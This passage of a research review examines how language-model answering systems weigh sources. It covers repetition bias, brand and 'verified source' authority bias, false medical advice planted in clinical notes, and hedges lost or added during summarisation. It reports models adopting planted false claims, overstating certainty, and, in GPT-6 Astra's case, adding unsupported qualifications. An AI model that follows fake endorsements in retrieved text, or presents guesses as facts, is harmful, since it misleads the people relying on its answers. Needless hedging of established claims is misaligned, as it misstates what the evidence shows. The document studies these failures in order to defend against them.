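The researchers then tested whether repetition could overcome the preference for government sources. In each of three tests, one government table contradicted information from social media. The table below shows how many percentage points the average preference moved from the baseline, which had one table from each side.

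| Social media information in the prompt | Average change | Side the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two different users | 33.90 | Social media |
| Two copies, both from the same user | 30.04 | Social media |
| One copy that names two users | 6.17 | Government |

Moving towards social media in the first test could be sensible, because two users who agree provide some extra evidence if they are independent. In the second test, the models saw the same table from the same user twice, which added no evidence, yet they moved almost as far. In the third, they had two users again but only one copy of the text, and they hardly moved. The models therefore responded mainly to the number of copies and very little to the number of sources. They even preferred a table with no source to one with a named source if the unsourced table appeared twice.

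People are also more likely to judge a statement true if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). In a simulation of social media, *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that only one of the models tested, Gemma-3-4b-it, rated repeated statements as truer in the way people do. The models in that experiment rated statements rather than choosing between conflicting tables, so the two results are compatible.

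An answering system can easily put the same text in a prompt twice, for example when several websites reprint a news agency's story. Deleting exact copies would have solved the problem in this experiment, but it wouldn't catch paraphrased ones. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased repetitions can override what a model learned in training, and that redundant documents can outweigh more varied evidence.

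The third test suggests another approach, merging passages that make the same claim and listing all their sources above a single copy. This would probably stop repetition from determining the answer, but it could also make the model undervalue real agreement, since naming a second user had so little effect. The system would then have to calculate separately how much weight to give that agreement.

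### Reducing the effect of repetition

The simplest remedy in *Whose Facts Win?* was telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to be influenced by repetition. This moved the models back towards their original preferences, but usually not all the way. Only the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, became consistent with its original ranking.

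Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers used two versions of Gemma-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. The "teacher" stayed as it was and saw each conflict without repetition. The "student" saw the same conflict both with and without a repeated table, and training adjusted it to reduce this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

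*D* measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second, which has four times the weight, penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice. Training used only newspapers and private people as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users, so the student couldn't succeed by memorising source types.

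The next table compares the original model with the fine-tuned one, which was also instructed to consider credibility. All figures are in percentage points, and those for the fine-tuned model are averages over seven training runs.

| Conflict | Measure | Original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | Preference for government | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| | Change caused by repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
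| Government against social media | Preference for government | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| | Change caused by repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the original model, repeating the social media table turned a small preference for government into a preference of about 30 points for social media. After fine-tuning, the same repetition left a preference of only about 2 points for government. That is a large improvement, but it was measured in one small model that picked between two answers without any written reasoning. The researchers don't know whether the method would work on ordinary prose or other kinds of conflict.

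### Named outlets, journals and shops

Tests with invented sources show how models treat a type of source, but real systems retrieve pages from publishers that appear many times in the models' training data. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on the names of real sources in three tasks. The models had to choose the news article that better met journalistic standards, the research paper better suited to a university reading list, and the online shop from which to buy a product. The two options in each task had essentially the same content, and the researchers varied the names attached to them.

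They calculated the percentage of comparisons each source won, then the standard deviation of those percentages. The standard deviation would be 0 for a model that ignored the names and about 29 percentage points for one that always followed a fixed ranking.

| Model | US political news outlets | Journals and conferences | Online shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 18.1 | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 19.6 | 14.7 | 20.2 |
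| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 19.0 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 10.7 | 5.8 | 0.0 |

Source names considerably affected the larger models and generally had a weaker effect on the smallest. The effect also depended on the subject. Papers labelled as coming from *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons about health but only 19% about computer vision. The electronics retailer Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is broadly what a developer would want, because a source's reliability also varies by subject.

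The form of a source's name also affected how often the model chose it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its full name, but only 53% when it gave its X handle, @apfactcheck. A system that labels passages should therefore convert addresses and handles to standard names first. It should use a checked list to do this, because a model may also favor an impostor whose name resembles a reputable outlet's.

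Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Models chose one of three articles, sometimes with the outlets' names hidden and sometimes with the names swapped. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and they often chose those names even when the researchers had attached them to articles from right-leaning outlets. Because the articles didn't change, much of the choice can be attributed to the label, though the swap can't establish which article was better.

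Telling models to ignore preconceptions about outlets and judge only the article's quality had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Instructions worked better when they gave the model something to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% when told to focus on price. Telling a model to prefer the newest guideline may work better than telling it to disregard famous names, although this experiment didn't test that.

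### The outlet's name against signs of good evidence

Most of these experiments changed the label and kept the writing constant. Liao and Cao (2026) varied both in *Brand-as-Memory*. They gave screenshots of news articles to vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each article had two versions with the same facts. One cited named sources and public records, while the other used anonymous sources and sensational wording. They put both versions under the names of four outlets with high reputations, such as Reuters, and four with low ones, such as the *National Enquirer*.

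The researchers then asked the model whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source" and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The table shows the probability of a "Yes", calculated from the average scores for one 7-billion-parameter model.

| Outlet | Well-sourced wording | Sensational wording |
|---|---|---|
| High reputation | 99% | 83% |
| Low reputation | 27% | 1% |

Both the label and the wording affected the result, but the label decided it when they conflicted. In a statistical comparison, the outlet's reputation had about 1.8 times as much influence as the wording. When the researchers asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers followed the wording and hardly depended on the outlet, so the model could detect the difference in sourcing.

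However, the main question probably exaggerates the label's importance. It is about the news source, not whether the article is true, so relying on the outlet's name is a reasonable way to answer it. The outlet's name outweighed the wording in five of the seven models tested, but the balance varied widely, with ratios from 0.44 to 3.44.

A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the effect by 89%, whereas a similar instruction largely failed in tests by Khan and colleagues. The tasks and models differed, and it isn't clear which difference explains the gap in results. A developer who relies on such an instruction should test it on the model and the kind of question the system will handle.

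### False advice in hospital notes and on social media

The largest study of how models handle false medical text appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Mahmud Omar and colleagues asked models to look for medical errors in three kinds of text, which *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes in detail. The first was real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that doctors had inserted. The second was 140 pieces of health misinformation from social media and public forums. The third was 300 simulated cases that doctors had checked.

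Reports disagree about how many models the study tested. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release from the lead researchers' institution, gives nine, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20. Both give more than a million prompts. The best-supported figures are 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, which appear in a summary credited to *The Lancet* in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*. An answering system that automatically preferred the institution's press release would have repeated the wrong number of models.

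Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that, with neutral prompts, the models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of cases for hospital notes and 8.9% for social media. Clinical language may therefore make models about five times as likely to accept a false claim. The article supports that reading by describing the false information in the two settings as the same or similar, and Science-Based Medicine also describes the claims as the same.

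But the two sets also differed in ways that could have contributed to the gap. Doctors had invented the false advice in the discharge notes, such as drinking cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed oesophagus. The social media set consisted of rumours already in circulation, including one about inserting garlic into the rectum. Some of those rumours are easier to recognise as false, and the models' training data may have included rebuttals of them. The false sentence in a discharge note also appeared among genuine recommendations.

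The simulated cases are another reason for caution. Doctors wrote them, presumably also in clinical language, yet models accepted relatively few of the false claims in them. To measure the effect of style, researchers would have to write the same false claim as both a discharge note and a forum post, with similar surrounding text.

The study came closer to isolating the effect of a label when it added endorsements to the claims. Science-Based Medicine reports that acceptance across all three kinds of text rose only from 32% to 35% when the prompt attributed the endorsement to a senior clinician. Appealing to the claim's popularity lowered acceptance to about one in eight. In *Whose Facts Win?*, by contrast, repeating a claim made models more likely to choose it. One possible explanation is that models have learned to treat "everyone agrees" as a sign of a bad argument, and a repeated table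 doesn't contain that sign. Omar and colleagues had also asked their models to look for errors, which may have made all persuasion less effective.

### Notes from a "verified source" and newer models

An endorsement had a much larger effect when nobody asked the model to look for errors. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, took trivia questions that each model had answered correctly and added a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. Seven of the eight models switched to the wrong answer in 45% to 88% of cases. The eighth, Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

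In the five downloadable models, the researchers also kept the wrong answer the same and changed only the wording of the note. In all five, a hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a "verified" one changed the most. The label therefore had an effect beyond that of the wrong answer alone. In most of the eight models, the verified source was also more persuasive than a user who claimed to be an expert. Training a model not to give in to its users may therefore do little to stop it from following a false source.

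Kumar and Chopra reduced the effect by finding a pattern of internal activity that appears when a prompt contains an endorsement, and subtracting it while the model ran. In Qwen3.5, this cut agreement with the false source on trivia from 42.7% to 5.2%. The reduction was only 16 to 30 percentage points in three other models, and about 3 points in Gemma 4. The researchers didn't test whether the models still benefited from correct sources, so some of the improvement may come from the models relying less on sources in general.

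The most recent evidence here comes from Kumar and Chopra, who published their results in September 2026 and included OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The other main experiments used older or smaller models. *Whose Facts Win?* tested Llama 3.1 and models of a similar age, Khan and colleagues' OpenAI models were GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, and the most resistant model in the *Lancet Digital Health* study was GPT-4o, which accepted 10.6% of the false claims. The repetition effect, the preferences among named outlets and the gap between hospital notes and social media still need testing on the leading models of late 2026.

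Larger models were generally better at rejecting false medical advice, but they also tended to have stronger preferences among named sources. GPT-5.4 was among the models that switched to the wrong answer, so a false label can mislead even a newer model, but the result for Gemini-3.1-Pro suggests that this isn't inevitable.

### When following authority helps and when it harms

A preference for authoritative sources is useful as long as the labels are true. Suppose a model always follows an official-looking page when it contradicts a forum post, and genuine official pages are right in 95% of these disagreements. If a tenth of the official-looking pages are fakes, and the fakes are always wrong, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, which is still far better than choosing at random.

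Fake pages are unlikely to be spread evenly across questions. A company that sells a useless cold remedy has a reason to publish official-looking pages about that remedy, but not about tax law. If half of the official-looking pages about the remedy are fake, the model is right only 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. In that case, the model's preference for official-looking pages helps on most questions but makes its answers less accurate on the targeted ones.

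Taking source labels from a curated list reduces this risk but may not remove it, because a model can still respond to words in the passage itself, such as "verified by senior clinicians". Developers therefore need to test the complete system with false endorsements in the retrieved text. Kumar and Chopra recommend measuring how well a model uses correct evidence as well as how well it rejects false claims, since a model that ignored every source would pass a test made up only of false ones.

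## How speculation turns into a stated fact

An answering system can mislead people even when its sources are genuine and honest. Suppose a phone owner writes on a forum, "I suspect the update drains the battery." The system later tells another owner, "The update drains the battery," and links to the post. The post doesn't support that answer, because its writer only suspected what the system states as fact.

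Epistemic status is how someone presented a claim, whether as an established finding, an inference, a forecast, a guess or a joke. Claims in the same publication share a source type but can differ in epistemic status.

### Conjectures in journals, measurements on forums

Most journal articles contain several kinds of claims. A paper on battery wear might report that cells lost 8% of their capacity over 300 charges, then suggest in its discussion that a coating could be responsible. The capacity loss is a measurement, but the coating explanation is a conjecture that the researchers may not have tested. Forum threads are mixed too. One phone owner might suspect that an update is draining the battery, while another has recorded the overnight loss of charge for five nights before the update and five nights after, and found that it rose from 4% to 9%. The second owner measured only one phone,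 but the result is better evidence about the update than the first owner's suspicion.

Weights based only on source type don't distinguish conjecture from measurement. The weights that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used for reranking would put the journal's conjecture well above a forum measurement equally similar to the query. A more accurate score for the journal wouldn't help, because it would raise or lower the journal's conjecture and its measurement together.

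How firmly someone states a claim is also different from how reliable it is. A guess can be right, and a supplement shop can state without hedging that its tablets cure colds. The system therefore needs to account for the basis for a claim as well as how firmly someone made it.

### One forum post, step by step

Suppose the full post reads: "I suspect the update drains the battery. I installed a new mail app the same day, though, so I'll remove that first." Two days later the owner adds, "It was the app." The table shows how a system could still attribute the battery drain to the update.

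| Step | Text after the step | What the system has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the thread into passages | "I suspect the update drains the battery." | The mail app, the follow-up and the date |
| Summarising the passage | "A user reports that the update drains the battery." | The hedge |
| Merging notes from several pages | "Known problem: update drains battery." | The speaker |
| Writing the answer | "The update drains the battery." | The last hint that this was someone's report |

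Splitting by post instead of by length would have kept the sentence about the mail app, and attaching the date and the owner's later posts would have kept the correction. The same problem affects scholarly books. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) notes that a qualifying clause can end up in the neighbouring passage.

At the second step, the system could have quoted the sentence instead of paraphrasing it. Informal hedges such as "I suspect" may be especially easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges. Formal hedges increased, but by less than the conversational ones decreased.

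Attributing each claim to its speaker would have prevented the loss at the third step. With all of this information, the model could have written that one owner suspected the update but later blamed a mail app.

Once one step drops the uncertainty in a post, later steps can't restore it, and a check on the finished answer may miss the change. A checker that compares the answer with the note "Known problem: update drains battery" will find full support, so it has to use the original post instead.

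### Google's glue-on-pizza answer

In the best-known case of an AI answer losing a claim's original status, the claim was apparently a joke. In May 2024, Google had just introduced AI Overviews to all US users, putting generated answers above its search results. One of them recommended adding "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. Fortune (2024) reported that the advice seemed to come from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier.

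Jokes often contain no hedge. People recognise them by their absurdity, their tone and the replies, but a system that takes one comment out of its thread loses the replies. Checking the type of source can also fail to identify a joke. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a blog post about the errors, the system answered "How many rocks should I eat?" from a satirical piece that a geological software company had republished on its website. A filter based on source type might well have approved the piece because of the company's connection to geology.

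Google responded by limiting satire and humour in these answers, as well as user-generated content where it could offer misleading advice. It still allowed some forum content, and said forums are often a great source of first-hand information.

### Summaries that overgeneralise

Scientific findings can lose their limits in a similar way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion:

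- A statement about a particular group becomes a statement about a whole category, as when a result for the patients in a trial becomes "the drug is effective".
- A result in the past tense moves to the present tense.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

In one study, the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary of the study called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

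The researchers tested two prompts, one that simply asked for a summary and one that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained at least one broad conclusion. Twenty of the abstracts themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
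| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Across the models and abstracts tested, the accuracy instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but they compare the effect to people thinking of a pink elephant because someone told them not to.

The models' summaries of the 100 full articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. These experts write for other doctors, so the comparison doesn't cover press officers or journalists, who have more reason to exaggerate.

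Some of the changes that count as overgeneralising are mild, such as turning "bariatric surgery was associated with" a lower rate of cancer into "is associated with", which would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the broader conclusions were true, and they note that many of them still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore keep a hedge but drop the limits on who or what the finding covers, so a system has to check that both are kept.

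### Whether models keep hedges

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how certainty changed when models rewrote text. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports, and asked for paraphrases, as well as newspaper-style versions of the scientific sentences and plain-language versions of the medical ones. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without knowing which was which. In one example, a report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on a chest scan, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

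| Task | Share of rewrites that changed the certainty |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing scientific findings | 37.5% to 64.0% |
| Rewriting them as news | 44.3% to 75.3% |
| Paraphrasing radiology findings | 24.3% to 38.3% |
| Simplifying them for patients | 12.5% to 26.8% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One exception was Llama 3.3, which lowered it more often on the medical sentences. The same judge found a change in 23.9% of news versions written by journalists, but the journalists may have had more information than the single sentence the models received.

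Repeated paraphrasing made the medical results worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. The 40% is less than the 67% that would result if each paraphrase had a separate 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty. With scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. A system that summarises a passage only once can therefore still lose much of the passage's caution.

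Larger models didn't solve the problem. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of the original in 55.7% of rewrites, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its smallest version (46.1% against 44.3%). Instructions to preserve the meaning and certainty and add nothing unsupported lowered the average for news from 64.3% to 41.9%. They also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which corrects the average bias but still leaves about two rewrites in five with the wrong certainty.

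The two studies had conflicting results on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at zero, most of them increases. The studies measured different things, but a developer shouldn't rely on a low temperature to preserve hedges.

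Some newer models make the opposite mistake. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) tested 12 models by having them revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT to hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, GPT-6 Astra added 1.30 qualifications per 100 words that the original text didn't support. By the same measure, the human-written paragraphs contained 0.04 and Claude Opus 5.5's versions 0.08. GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%.

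Two PhD students checked the model's changes against the full papers. The retractions mostly corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications told a careful reader nothing new. These extra qualifications disappeared when Liao and colleagues asked the model only to polish the text, and most came back when they asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph. A developer who tells a model to be careful may therefore get doubts about well-established claims. Answers should match the source's certainty, and hedging every claim fails to do that, just as overstating does.

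Doctors who correct AI-drafted notes also both add and remove hedges. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 62,811 sections of medical notes that AI had drafted from conversations with patients, in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*. In the text they reworded, doctors added hedging to 4,803 sections where there had been none and removed all of it from 3,135. The most common substitution was "possibly" in place of "likely". The researchers didn't compare the drafts with the conversations, so it's unknown whether the AI had removed hedges that the doctors spoke.

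The documents a system retrieves may already have lost some of their hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. The timing is consistent with AI editing removing hedges, but other changes in the field could also have contributed.

### Belief and knowledge

To report a guess properly, a model has to distinguish between someone believing a claim and the claim being true. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested this with 24 models and 13,000 questions. When a user stated a belief in the form "I believe that…", models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false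 belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead.

The models did much better with other people's beliefs, which matter more for an answering system. With statements such as "Mary believes that…", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% when the belief was false, compared with 15.5% for older models.

The problem with users' own beliefs seems to come largely from models answering the wrong question. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten downloadable models statements such as "I suppose that X" and asked, "Do I suppose that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. With "I believe", it was 28 points lower for false claims, and with "I seriously doubt", it was 14 points higher.

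Telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four verbs such as "believe" and "think". Requiring them to check lowered their accuracy to 37.2%. An answering system still needs to check facts at some point, so the safest design is probably to record what each person claimed, without judging it, and then compare those claims with the evidence in a separate step.

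### Detecting hedges and speakers automatically

Programs can find many hedged sentences, but a list of words isn't enough, because "may" expresses doubt in "the update may drain the battery" and permission in "patients may take the tablets with food". Researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of hedged sentences a program finds with the share of its findings that are correct. A perfect program scores 100. *You should probably read this* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports a score of about 70 on sentences from Wikipedia and cites about 86 as the best earlier result on biomedical text. Wikipedia is harder partly because the task includes vague attributions such as "some believe".

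Current language models can also judge how strong a hedge is. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick consistently assigned higher probabilities to statements containing "almost certain" than to statements containing "unlikely".

Working out who holds a belief is much harder. In the sentence "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the company presents the change as fact, but the writer doesn't vouch for it. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models on news text annotated to separate the writer's beliefs from those of people and organisations mentioned in the text. The best F1 score was 78.9 for the writer's beliefs and 25.3 for the others. The test is strict, since the speaker, the event and the degree of belief all have to match, and the models are now old. But the best model's most common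 error on the attributed beliefs was naming the wrong speaker. A forum records who wrote each post, so the difficulty arises mainly when a post reports what someone else believes, as in "My brother says the shop told him it's the update".

Comparing a summary with its source may be more practical than scoring each one separately. In tests by Belem and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini's comparisons correlated at 0.47 with the average human judgment, while a typical individual's correlated at 0.34. An older kind of program that scored each text separately did worse than GPT-5.4-mini. People agreed only weakly with one another, so small differences in certainty have no clear right answer. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) provides a checklist for such comparisons, which includes whether a summary omits hedges, attributes a claim to a different source, or presents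 a speculative idea as an established fact.

The wording of the finished answer is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers from the models tested contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the difference was too small to reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Storing the status with the claim

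A system can preserve status by storing a short record for each claim when it first processes the document. For the forum post, the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The update drains the battery |
| Speaker | The phone's owner, in a forum post |
| Status | Guess, later withdrawn |
| Basis | Noticed after installing the update and a mail app on the same day |
| Date | 3 March, withdrawn on 5 March |
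| Original words | "I suspect the update drains the battery." |

Some systems that store an AI agent's notes between conversations keep similar records. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores a claim with its evidence, scope and status. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a system that keeps its opinions separate from facts and records a time and a confidence score for each opinion. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) separates facts tied to a source from inferences that may change. These systems mostly store information about users and past tasks, but the same fields would work for web pages.

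A status label alone may not stop a system from treating a guess as fact. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a study of how stored notes turn hearsay into apparent fact, found that a note's confident phrasing affected what models did, while its source and a passive tag attached to it had no effect. The paper recommends preserving the claim's status when the system first records it. In practice, this means giving the model "One owner suspects that the update drains the battery" instead of "The update drains the battery" with the label "guess". A model can still miss the hedge, so the system also needs a second source before it relies on the claim.

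The answer's wording can then follow the record:

| Status | Wording in the answer |
|---|---|
| Established finding | "The update increases battery use." |
| Single measurement | "One owner measured a rise in overnight loss from 4% to 9%." |
| Guess | "One owner suspects the update but hasn't tested this." |
| Forecast | "The manufacturer expects to release a fix in April." |
| Joke | Leave it out, unless the question is about the joke |

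When a forecast comes with a probability, a program can choose hedging words to match it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) does this by giving a model hedging words that fit a target level of confidence and asking it to rewrite the answer with them. A guess usually comes without a number, and the system shouldn't invent one. Rewriting can change how certain a claim sounds, so the system should compare the final sentence with the record before showing it.

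### Whether to exclude speculation

Because guesses are easily restated as facts, a developer might want to keep them out of the index altogether. This is sensible for some questions. For example, a parent who asks for the maximum dose of a child's medicine needs the current guideline, and including a stranger's guess would only add risk.

For other questions, such as who will win next month's election or what is wrong with a newly updated phone, speculation may be all there is. Speculation also helps with open scientific questions. Nobody knows what dark matter is made of, but an answer that explains the main hypotheses and the evidence for each is more useful than one that stops there.

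A filter that removes hedged text would also favour careless sources. Medical reviewers often write that a treatment "probably" makes little difference, because the evidence is good but not conclusive. A shop that sells cold remedies may simply write that they work. The filter would drop the review and keep the advertisement, and it would give publishers a reason to stop hedging.

There is more reason to leave guesses out when a system can't keep them marked as guesses, and the results from Belem and colleagues suggest that many systems can't do so reliably. A developer can test this by putting 200 hedged posts through the whole system and counting how many answers keep both the hedge and the speaker. If 120 do, the system misreports two in five guesses, which is too many for questions about medicines but might be tolerable for restaurant tips. If 195 do, there is much less reason to exclude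 guesses.

The phone owner could then get an answer such as: "One owner suspected the update but later blamed a mail app. Another measured faster overnight battery loss after installing the update. Neither report shows that it affects all phones, so I'd first check which apps are using the most power."

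## When many pages repeat one claim

A system that requires a second source before relying on a claim still has to check that the second source adds evidence. If five websites report that an update drains a phone's battery, five owners may have noticed the problem, or four of the sites may have copied one owner's post. Language models are bad at telling these cases apart, because they respond more to the number of copies in the prompt than to the number of independent sources. The system therefore has to identify which pages are copies before the model writes the answer.

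### How much agreement should change belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. A claim with a 20% chance of being true has odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule multiplies these odds by the evidence's likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

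Suppose a forum post that blames the update is twice as likely to appear if the update really drains the battery than if it doesn't, giving the post a likelihood ratio of 2. The post might appear even if the update doesn't drain the battery, because some owners will blame an update for a worn-out battery. A laboratory test on dozens of phones might have a ratio of 20. The table shows how different evidence would change a starting probability of 20%. All these numbers are illustrative.

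| Evidence | Calculation | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent posts | 1/4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Five copies of one post | 1/4 × 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| One strong source | 1/4 × 20 | 5 to 1 | 83% |

Five posts outweigh the laboratory test if they are independent, but copies of a single post add almost no evidence. Other sites are about as likely to copy a post whether it is true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds.

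Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the posts' errors are independent. Two owners who installed the same faulty mail app could both wrongly blame the update without seeing each other's posts. Multiplying their ratios would then overstate the evidence their agreement provides.

### Text, dates, links and common origins

The most obvious sign of copying is shared text. A program can split each page into overlapping runs of three words, then divide the number of runs two pages share by the number of distinct runs across both. "The update drains the battery overnight" has four runs, and "Warning: the update drains the battery fast" has five. They share three of six distinct runs, so they score 50%. "Phones lose charge while you sleep since Tuesday's patch" makes much the same claim but scores 0 against both. This method misses paraphrases, which a language model can produce in seconds.

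Publication order can help show who copied whom. If one site repeats another's changes within an hour, week after week, it is probably copying them. In their survey of truth discovery, Li and colleagues describe a method that infers copying from such update histories. A single early date is much weaker evidence, since publishers can backdate pages and both sites may have copied a third.

Links and credits are more direct evidence of a shared origin. If ten newspapers credit the same news agency story, their articles have one origin, even if their editors changed the headline. But many pages copy a claim without crediting anyone.

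Pages that repeat the same claim can also share a source that is years old. In September 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online without a clear date. Other services passed it on as news, and the airline's shares lost about three quarters of their value before trading stopped. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions this "second bankruptcy" as an example of a false story that spread across several sources.

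### Why shared mistakes reveal copying

Two good sources often agree because both are right, so agreement on true answers is weak evidence of copying. Agreement on a false answer is stronger evidence, because a question usually has only one true answer but many possible false ones, and two sources working separately are unlikely to pick the same false one. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava built a copy-detection method on this reasoning in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009).

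Their example has five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all of them. Source 3 is wrong about three, and sources 4 and 5 copied from it, so a majority vote gets those three wrong. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three scientists and are right about each, whereas sources 3 and 4 share three false answers.

The method calculates the odds that two sources are dependent. For a test on real data, Dong and colleagues assumed that 20% of pairs were dependent, that copiers copied 80% of their answers, that sources were wrong 20% of the time, and that each question had 100 possible wrong answers. With these settings, their formula multiplies the odds of copying as follows:

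| Two sources give | Odds of copying multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The same true answer | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | about 400 |
| Different answers | 0.2 |

The starting odds of copying are again 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Sources 1 and 2 share three true answers and differ on two, which lowers the probability to about 2%. A single shared false answer would raise it from 20% to 99%. In an example from *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), two sources name "Atlantic" as the capital of New Jersey. This shared error makes copying about 49 times as likely, whereas each true capital that two other sources share raises the odds by only about 1%.

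A shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying when there are few possible wrong answers. With two possible wrong answers instead of 100, a shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by about 8, which raises the probability from 20% to 67%. Many questions people ask an answering system are close to yes-or-no, such as whether antibiotics shorten a cold, and thousands of people are mistaken about that without having copied a particular page. Dong and colleagues offer an extension for cases where some wrong answers are more common than others, but a system would have to know which ones are common.

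Detecting copying also requires identifying which answers are false, so the method estimates copying in the same repeated rounds that other truth discovery methods use to estimate answers and accuracy. It has to do this from the first round. Otherwise, a heavily copied source wins the early votes, and the method then treats the mistakes it shares with its copiers as correct answers.

Copiers can contribute facts of their own, so ignoring them completely would waste evidence. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain how the method counts only the independent fraction of each vote. Suppose five posts certainly depend on one another, and there is an 80% chance that a copier copied any given claim. The first post counts as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and so on, totaling about 1.25. If each full vote has a likelihood ratio of 2, the posts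 together raise a 20% probability to 37%, slightly more than the 33% they would give if the other four were pure copies.

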